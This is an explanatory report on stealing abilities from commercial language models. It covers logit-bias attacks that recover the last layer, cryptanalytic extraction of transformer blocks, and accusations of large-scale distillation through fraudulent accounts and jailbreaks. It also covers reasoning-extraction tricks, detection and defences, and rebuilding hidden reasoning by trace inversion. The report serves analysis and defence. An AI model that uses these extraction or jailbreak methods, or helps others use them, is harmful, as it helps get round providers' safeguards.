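The last layer is a small part of a large model. Meta's LLaMA 65B has a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the model's total. The unknown matrix *G* would contain another 67 million numbers. The attack recovers nothing from the layers that compute the hidden vector, and those layers perform nearly all the model's computation. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and Finlayson and colleagues thought that knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor improve its own model.

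Even narrowing down *G* is impractical for large models. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches and turns into a many-dimensional ellipse. A client that could find the exact ellipse would know *G* up to a rotation or reflection. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with 1 million parameters. They estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Computing time is a worse obstacle because it grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the time by 64. A rough extrapolation for the 70-billion-parameter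 model came to thousands of years on 64 processors. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) cites a somewhat faster algorithm, but its running time still grows with at least the fourth power of the hidden size.

Some smaller facts about a model are much easier to recover. Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only one API call to learn which number format a model uses for its logits (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*). They searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 returned log-probabilities, turns each into a number that a given format can represent exactly. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one.

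### Beyond the last layer

The low-rank argument works because the last layer is a plain matrix multiplication. Earlier layers include non-linear steps, and Carlini's group wrote in their post that a single such step is enough to break the attack. They answered "Probably not" when asked whether the attack could be extended to a whole model.

A separate line of research, using methods from code-breaking, recovers whole networks, but only small, simple ones. It began with networks built from *ReLU* units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The attacker changes the input by tiny amounts and looks for points where the output's slope suddenly changes, because each point reveals one unit's weights. Carlini and colleagues explained why these attacks do not work on commercial language models. An API accepts tokens, which an attacker cannot change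 by tiny amounts. The models are also far larger, contain other kinds of component and return numbers of limited precision.

Researchers have since removed some of these obstacles. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, found that replacing ReLU with smoother units, or keeping the type of unit secret, gives no effective protection. But an attacker who sees only the network's final choice, not its scores, may face a much harder task than researchers had thought. An attack published in 2025 appeared to recover weights efficiently from such outputs, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a single unit that almost never switches off can block it, and that finding inputs that switch such a unit off gets exponentially harder in deeper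 networks. They proposed a workaround that operates across layers.

Language models are *transformers*, stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an *attention* part, which sets how much each token draws on the others, and a feed-forward network, which then processes the result. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can recover the weights of a single attention unit, or *head*, in isolation. The head takes any list of vectors and returns one number. If the attacker submits one vector, all the attention goes to it and the output depends only on the head's output weights, so *d* queries reveal those weights for vectors of length *d*. If the attacker submits two vectors, they can use the output to calculate how the head divided its attention between them. A simple formula converts that share into the underlying score, which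 gives one linear equation in the remaining weights. About *d*² queries are enough to solve for all of them, or nearly 17 million when *d* is 4,096.

Real models use many heads side by side, and Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that different weights can then produce exactly the same outputs. This rules out finding the original weights, but a thief would be satisfied with any equivalent set, and by the end of 2026 several teams had recovered such sets. The most complete result for a single block was published in December, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026). They first estimated the combined effect of all the heads and used that to recover the feed-forward network. They then separated the heads and adjusted everything together to fit the block's outputs. Their largest block had 1,049,088 parameters and took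 about 268,000 queries in most number formats. All 72 test runs succeeded, and the recovered block's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent even in the coarsest 16-bit format.

These attackers had far more access than any API client. They could submit arbitrary vectors in place of tokens and read the block's output vector directly. The block also had random weights and no information about word order. Zheng and colleagues report that a November 2026 study by Lin and colleagues recovered several layers together, but that the models were small and synthetic and the attacker saw the final internal vector for every token at very high precision. A commercial model has dozens of blocks, and its client sees at most some token probabilities after the last one. Zheng and colleagues list trained models and several connected blocks as future work.

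Full recovery becomes realistic when a client can see a model's internal values. In some designs for private computation, the provider runs its model on the client's encrypted data. To save time, the client computes some steps on internal values that the provider has randomly shuffled. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, worked out the order and recovered close approximations of the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about $1 in queries. A provider that adopts such a design to protect its client's data could therefore reveal its model's weights.

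### What the defences cost honest clients

Removing the logit bias is the most reliable defence against the 2024 attacks, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover all the logits without it. But clients use logit bias to force an answer into a fixed format, to block unwanted words and to imitate fine-tuning by shifting a large model's logits. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let clients block words but would not support the other two uses.

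Withholding log-probabilities while still letting clients set a logit bias is a weaker defense. A client can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the highest logit. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

This defence also causes problems for clients who need to know how confident the large model is. Some use its probabilities for routing, and others check its *calibration*, meaning whether answers given 80 per cent probability are right 80 per cent of the time. A client with access to log-probabilities can learn from one query that the model gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent. Without them, the client has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, and after 100 paid queries its estimate still has a standard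 error of 4 percentage points.

Returning only the top few log-probabilities hides part of the distribution, and the size of that part depends on the prompt. If the five visible tokens account for 97 per cent of the probability, the hidden tokens account for 3 per cent. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) proves that the copier's remaining uncertainty about the distribution shrinks to this hidden share when the API returns true log-probabilities. The visible values can also reveal private details of the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits carried information about things the user had not asked about.

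A provider can round log-probabilities to one decimal place and still give clients values accurate enough for most routing. A true probability of 0.80, for example, comes back as between about 0.76 and 0.84. But rounding may give little protection, since Zheng and colleagues succeeded with 16-bit outputs, and Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that their single-head attack can tolerate small errors. Noise can disrupt an attack more because it adds false dimensions, but enough noise to stop the attack may also make the model less useful. If the noise is fresh for each query, an attacker can repeat queries and average it away, at extra cost.

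A provider can also disguise the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues padded the small GPT-2 with weak random dimensions so that its hidden size appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768, with almost no effect on its predictions. This only misleads an attacker about the width. Changing the architecture would be more thorough, but they propose adding a non-linear step after the logits' usual bottleneck, which requires a final matrix whose size grows with the square of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix would have at least 10 billion weights.

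Query limits leave the model's outputs unchanged. The attack needs at least *h* logits for each prompt, where *h* is the model's hidden size, so a provider could cap the number of biased queries per prompt. It would have to set the cap independently of *h*, or the cap would reveal the hidden size. Because an attacker can open many accounts, the provider would also have to pool records across all its customers, which would reduce everyone else's privacy. Monitoring for suspicious use has the same difficulty. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query in such an attack can look ordinary, and that the attack becomes detectable only over many requests.

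Most providers withhold log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to them, and only for a few models. That may slightly overstate it, since Zhang and colleagues also obtained log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0. On the few OpenAI models that still gave access, a client could work out any token's log-probability using the logit bias, so the last-layer attack remained possible at a higher price.

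## How is large-scale copying detected, and how strong is the evidence against those accused?

To stop a client from copying its model's abilities, a provider has to identify the copier among its clients, usually from patterns that appear only across many requests, and then find out who is behind the accounts. Since 2025, American AI companies and the US government have accused eight Chinese companies of adversarial distillation. There is strong evidence that someone ran organised campaigns. The evidence against particular companies is good in parts, but it relies on records the accusers have mostly not made public. How much the copied data improved anyone's model remains unknown.

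### The accusations

Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of using jailbreaks to obtain reasoning traces that OpenAI's API normally hid, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* OpenAI gave more detail to a US House committee in 2026. In passages quoted by Just Security, it said DeepSeek employees wrote programs to collect American models' answers for distillation and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. DeepSeek's web training data already contained OpenAI answers, which could explain why the two companies' models sound alike but not why DeepSeek employees would have written the programs OpenAI described.

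In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three companies of large-scale copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, though DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so even ordinary use by these companies would have broken its rules.

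CyberScoop reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts in six weeks. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's leading model, Fable, to develop its new Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier*, 2026).

By September Anthropic's counts were much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five companies:

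| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What the company did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its customers' requests to Claude, saved some exchanges and extracted reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Much the same as Moonshot |
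| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning and to grade answers |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |

Anthropic also named SenseTime for buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax again for setting up a resale service through a shell company. It gave no counts in either case.

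The same month, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. The agencies advise providers to monitor for distillation, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

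On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described a campaign it had stopped that summer. It says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, but did not break its encryption or reach stored conversations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot.

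### Telling a distiller from a customer

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts the warning signs of copying into four kinds: what users request in their prompts, who holds the account, where the requests come from, and how the account is used over time.

Individual prompts often look harmless. One example from Anthropic tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning", a request any business might make. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

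Repetition and narrow focus are common in honest work too. A hospital that sorts 50,000 letters may send the same instructions 50,000 times, and a firm that tests models sends long lists of hard questions. The content of the requests helps to distinguish copying from honest work. Someone training a model wants material that most customers have little use for, such as full reasoning behind answers they already have, grades for large batches of another model's attempts, or thousands of new tasks with solutions. DeepSeek's prompts, for example, gave Claude a finished response and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced it.

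Links between accounts are often better evidence of copying than anything a single account does. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing, as if one large job had been split among them. An honest client has little reason to disguise a large job as the work of hundreds of unrelated users. The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest comparing a subscription's price with how much its holder uses it, and looking for new accounts that go straight to their usage limit. They say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

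When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Many enthusiastic customers also switch on the first day, so this would be weak evidence without the other signs.

The number of requests per account is a poor guide, as the accusers' own figures show:

| Traffic | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
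| Prompts OpenAI flagged on 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot's relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, as first reported | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 42 | About 27 |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |

A request limit strict enough to flag the users in the top row would also flag nearly everyone who uses a chatbot at work. Only the last row has an unusually high volume, about one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night.

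Resellers do most of the spreading of requests across accounts. Commercial proxy services, which the agencies and Anthropic call "transfer stations", open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards or API keys, then sell access to people the provider would turn away. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against a network of this size. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the activity first, then act against all its accounts together.

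A provider also sees only part of the traffic to its own model. CNAS points out that requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's provider. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass requests to many providers and can use their own credentials instead of the client's. A campaign that uses several of these channels may look small to each company that handles part of it.

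Purchased transcripts are harder still to detect. SenseTime bought the conversations of real users asking their own questions, so the requests had none of the repetition or narrow focus that reveals a distiller. The provider would have to find the reseller that kept the records, and even then it might not learn who bought them.

### From suspicious traffic to a named company

Linking coordinated accounts to a company requires separate evidence. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February "with high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's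 published product plans, and that it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Evidence of this kind is standard in investigations of computer intrusions, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic was wrong about all three companies. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the records behind them. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic had not announced lawsuits against the companies, so no opponent in court could demand those records. The September report is more detailed but also leaves out the underlying records. For instance, it says that DeepSeek tagged certain customers' requests inside its own systems before passing them to Claude, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic learned this.

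When companies use the same resellers, the counts attributed to each company are less certain than the identities of the companies involved. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If one pool serves several companies and an unknown number of private customers, the provider has to work out which traffic came from whom, and an outsider cannot tell how accurately it did so.

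The accused companies also used Claude for purposes other than distillation. Alibaba used it to help build software for training its models. According to the agencies, MiniMax used the programming tool Claude Code in its own development work and tried to trick it into presenting itself as a MiniMax product. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers' questions. That may be a fraud on the customers, but the answers are training data only if a company trains on them. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. The number used for training could be well below the 23 million in the table.

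OpenAI has offered less evidence. Johnson reports that it gave no technical evidence for linking the July campaign to Moonshot and declined to add any "for security reasons". OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Anthropic provides some support, having reported three weeks earlier that Moonshot was moving protected reasoning from one session to another to expose it, much as OpenAI described. But Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, so the two companies' findings may not be independent.

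The articles reporting the accusations include little comment from the accused companies. Moonshot had not answered CyberScoop's request for comment on Kimi K3 by the time its article was published, and Lichtenberg's article has no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

The accusers have commercial reasons to make these charges, because the Chinese companies compete with them, often by giving away models that customers would otherwise pay for. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. It argued that people wrongly take the Chinese companies' fast progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on copied American models. Lichtenberg says the public reacted sceptically, partly because Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.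 That history weakens Anthropic's moral position, but it is not evidence about whether the campaigns took place. Making an accusation is somewhat embarrassing for a company, because it has to admit that its defences let millions of requests through.

### Problems in the government's lists

The joint advisory has the backing of three agencies, but its passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot mainly list models and skills without explaining how the agencies know this. Some of the entries do not fit the dates given.

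The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Three of the twelve were released after that period: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. The original V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of the listed models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, so some of the later models could have contributed to those. The list also includes a "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano, which was released in April 2025.

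Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone can download and run it without an account, so training on its answers isn't theft of restricted abilities. Its inclusion in a document about the extraction of proprietary abilities is odd.

These look like mistakes made in compiling the advisory, perhaps by merging records that covered different periods. They do not show that the campaigns were invented. But readers cannot use the advisory to establish which model contributed to which, and it independently supports the companies' accusations only if the agencies had their own evidence.

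The most serious specific charge, that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, is also hard to confirm from what Anthropic has said. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more restricted models related to it. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. The customer requests that Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model. The remainder might have gone to Fable, so Anthropic's account and the government's could both be true, but the public evidence for the claim about K3 is mostly the government's own assertion.

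### What the copied data was worth

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges received the most attention in February, though they were the smallest of the three totals. Lambert thought they would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and were probably the work of a small team. DeepSeek used more than five times as many samples to distill R1 into smaller models. If a developer used the exchanges to grade answers instead, and sampled 16 answers to each question, 150,000 grades would cover only about 9,400 questions once. Lambert also thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers live during training, because its access was so scattered.

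Gudibande and colleagues taught a model a narrow skill with 6,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges might help with one type of task. But they would be far too few to explain a leading general-purpose model. This objection about size is weaker against the later accusations, since Anthropic attributes 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July alone.

For Moonshot and MiniMax, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. He called this a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. By comparison, his institute's Olmo 3 had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. CNAS cites the same estimate and argues that, even divided among the three companies, it exceeds the entire fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1 "by orders of magnitude". This is an overstatement, because CNAS puts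 R1's set at 6.4 billion tokens, and an equal three-way split of Lambert's range would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The split was also far from equal. On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's share was only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set.

Buying this much data is cheap by the standards of the industry. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation produced 2,000 tokens, and that the buyer paid $15 per million tokens and nothing for its prompts. The total would be 32 billion tokens and $480,000. The result depends heavily on the length of the exchanges:

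| Exchanges | 2,000 tokens each | 10,000 tokens each | 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February: 150,000 | $4,500 | $22,500 | $56,250 |
| All three companies, February: 16 million | $480,000 | $2.4 million | $6 million |
| Alibaba, September: 151 million | $4.5 million | $22.7 million | $56.6 million |

Long prompts would raise these costs, while shared subscriptions and stolen API keys would lower them. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. At these prices, the 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have added at most about 1 per cent to that figure. The agencies may be referring to much larger purchases from OpenAI, or to what DeepSeek would have spent developing such data itself, but the public figures support neither reading.

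A low price does not show how much the data helped. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the starting model nor either set of data. At full scale, the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on tests of abstract reasoning, but this could be because they copied programming skill or because their makers worked harder on it. CNAS instead argues from the companies' behaviour. If distillation were not worthwhile, it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for well-funded companies to put so much effort into it. That is reasonable evidence that the companies expected a benefit, but little evidence of how large the benefit was.

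Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate its own attempts rather than take them from another company's model. He sees API access more as a substitute for scarce chips, since a company can buy answers when it can't buy enough chips to generate them. His view seems more plausible than the agencies' view that distillation is the core of these companies' work. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the agencies speak only of "billions" extracted by all six companies. Distillation does have some role in reinforcement learning, though, because companies can use a large model to grade attempts.

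### Why false alarms can outnumber distillers

A detector that is rarely wrong about honest requests can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. If a share *p* of all requests are distillation, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the proportion of flagged requests that really are distillation is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. If 1 per cent of a million requests are distillation, it flags 9,500 of those 10,000 requests and 990 others, so about 91 per cent of the flagged requests are distillation. If only 0.01 per cent are distillation, it flags 95 of those 100 requests and about 1,000 others, and the share falls to about 9 per cent.

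The true share of requests that are distillation varies with the provider and the date. Alibaba's 3 million exchanges on its busiest day would be 1 per cent of the total if the provider handled 300 million requests that day, or 0.01 per cent if it handled 30 billion. If a provider drove away 99 of every 100 distillation requests, the share would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and the provider's alarms would go from mostly right to mostly wrong even though the detector had not changed.

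Providers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If an alarm required two flagged requests from the same account, and the detector's mistakes were independent, it would catch about 90 per cent of distillers and wrongly flag one honest client in a million. Even if only 0.01 per cent of clients were distillers, about 99 per cent of alarms would then be correct. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a hospital whose standard instructions trigger the detector once will trigger it every time it uses them. Two different kinds of sign, such as an unusual request for reasoning and a payment card shared with 50 other accounts, are therefore stronger evidence than the same sign twice.

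Providers can also match their response to the strength of the evidence. A client can usually recover from one blocked request, but a mistaken ban could shut down a product built on the provider's model. Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident they belong to a campaign, and that it may check a user's identity when the signs of abuse are weaker.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

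On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported "early evidence" that its new defences had cut the amount of data distillers were harvesting by around 90 to 99 per cent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). 许 describes three layers of defence in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The first restricts what clients can do with Claude's reasoning. On the newest models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning.

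Next, a two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning, including requests to translate it or to write it between special tags. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. A client that sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to ten of them wrongly blocked if its work were typical, and more if its prompts resembled a distiller's.

Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. A distiller that tests thousands of phrasings therefore pays for nearly all its failures, though honest clients also pay for some requests blocked by mistake. Before the change, one company had run over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find the few that worked.

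Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million. CNAS had argued that providers have strong incentives to stop distillation because helping a competitor costs them more than the sales are worth. But Anthropic says the industry's incentives often favour allowing it, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

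Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower. This figure covers only reasoning tokens, which are probably the most valuable part of the output. A distiller can still train on Claude's final answers and on summaries of its reasoning. In Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Blocking nearly all the full reasoning therefore removes much less than 90 per cent of what a copier can gain.

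The range is also wide. If exchanges fell in the same proportion as reasoning tokens, a 99 per cent reduction would leave 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million, while a 90 per cent reduction would leave 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies had in February. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If a company found a method the classifier misses, or switched to buying transcripts from resellers, the figures would show a reduction even though the company was still copying the model.

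Some distillers may simply have moved to other models. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's skills in computer security. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' protections to be weaker. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other providers and hosting platforms to adopt similar defences.

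## Does hiding a model's reasoning prevent imitation?

Hiding a model's reasoning makes imitation harder and less complete, but a copier can still learn much from what is visible. In an OpenAI experiment, a student model that saw only summaries of a large model's reasoning usually did worse than one that saw all of it. Other researchers had a second model write plausible reasoning from the answers and summaries, then trained student models on that reasoning. In 2026, outsiders also found ways to read reasoning that providers had encrypted.

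### Summaries and encrypted traces

A final answer usually leaves out the failed attempts, checks and changes of plan behind it. When a model repairs a program, for example, its reasoning trace may include an incorrect first diagnosis and the evidence that ruled it out. OpenAI says that extracting these traces can reveal information withheld from the answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. DeepSeek's distilled models had already shown how much a student model can learn from such traces.

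Most large providers therefore show clients only a summary of the reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) estimates from the token counts in OpenAI's bills that GPT-5 mini wrote about 3,200 tokens of reasoning per question and returned a summary of about 690 tokens.

The large model needs its full reasoning again later in the conversation. Without it, an agent twenty steps into a repair would lose its reasons for the first nineteen. A provider could store the reasoning on its own servers. According to a study quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, the leading providers instead send it to the client as encrypted text, which the client cannot read, and the client's software sends it back with the next request.

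### OpenAI's experiment

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which reports a test of how much the summaries protect against imitation. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the details. A teacher model of the same class as OpenAI's Astra models worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, the first on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the second on the full traces. Finally, it gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

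OpenAI scored the students on two security tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The students had limited reasoning budgets, the largest about 520,000 weighted output tokens. The table shows their scores in per cent.

| Stage and reasoning budget | Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, largest | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
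| Before reinforcement learning, largest | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, largest | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, largest | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

At the largest budget, training on the full traces gave the best results every time. Although the teacher had done only permitted, defensive work, the student trained on all its reasoning became better at exploiting weaknesses. OpenAI concluded that a large collection of full traces can pass on skills beyond the tasks it contains, and that protecting the traces limits this.

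The last row shows the reverse. OpenAI's figures don't explain why, but a student that has learned to reason at length may use up its token budget before it reaches an answer. If so, hiding the traces protects less against a copier who wants a cheap, quick model than against one who can afford long runs. Someone looking for software weaknesses would probably pay for the long runs.

The experiment shows that full traces can be more useful than summaries, but not how much more useful they usually are, because both students came from the same starting model. A student with stronger skills might need the traces less, and a smaller one might be unable to use them. The scores might also shift by several points if the training were repeated, though chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the gap appeared on two tests and at both stages of training. OpenAI says it will repeat the work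 with other students and training procedures.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from what is visible

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech published a challenge to this kind of protection in March. Their method, *trace inversion*, trains one model to write reasoning that could have led to a given answer. This reasoning has to be useful for training, but it doesn't have to match what the large model wrote.

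The researchers began with an open model that shows its reasoning, which they called the surrogate. They summarized its traces on 10,000 public questions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reconstruct each full trace from the question, answer and summary. They then asked GPT-5 mini 10,000 different questions, for $70.13, and had the Qwen model write a trace for each reply. Finally, they trained student models on the invented traces and GPT-5 mini's answers.

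In Zhang and colleagues' headline result, a Qwen student scored 77.6 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 56.8 per cent when trained on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries alone. That gain looks much smaller alongside their other results. JEEBench, in the last column, is a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

| What the Qwen student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
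|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8 | 11.7 |
| Rebuilt traces, with R1 as the surrogate | 77.6 | 42.3 |
| R1's own traces, without GPT-5 mini | 79.8 | 44.8 |
| Rebuilt traces, with a 1.5-billion-parameter surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| That small surrogate's own traces, without GPT-5 mini | 63.2 | 19.7 |

The student already scored 71.2 per cent on MATH500 before any of this training, and training on bare answers and summaries lowered its score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that short answers disrupt the reasoning patterns of a model that its developer has already tuned carefully. The gain was 6.4 points over the student's original score, and 20.8 points over its score after training on answers and summaries.

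A copier could also have done slightly better for free by training on the traces of DeepSeek's R1, which gave 79.8 per cent. R1 is an open model about as good at these problems as GPT-5 mini. The experiment with R1 as the surrogate therefore does not show that the student gained anything from GPT-5 mini that it could not have got from R1.

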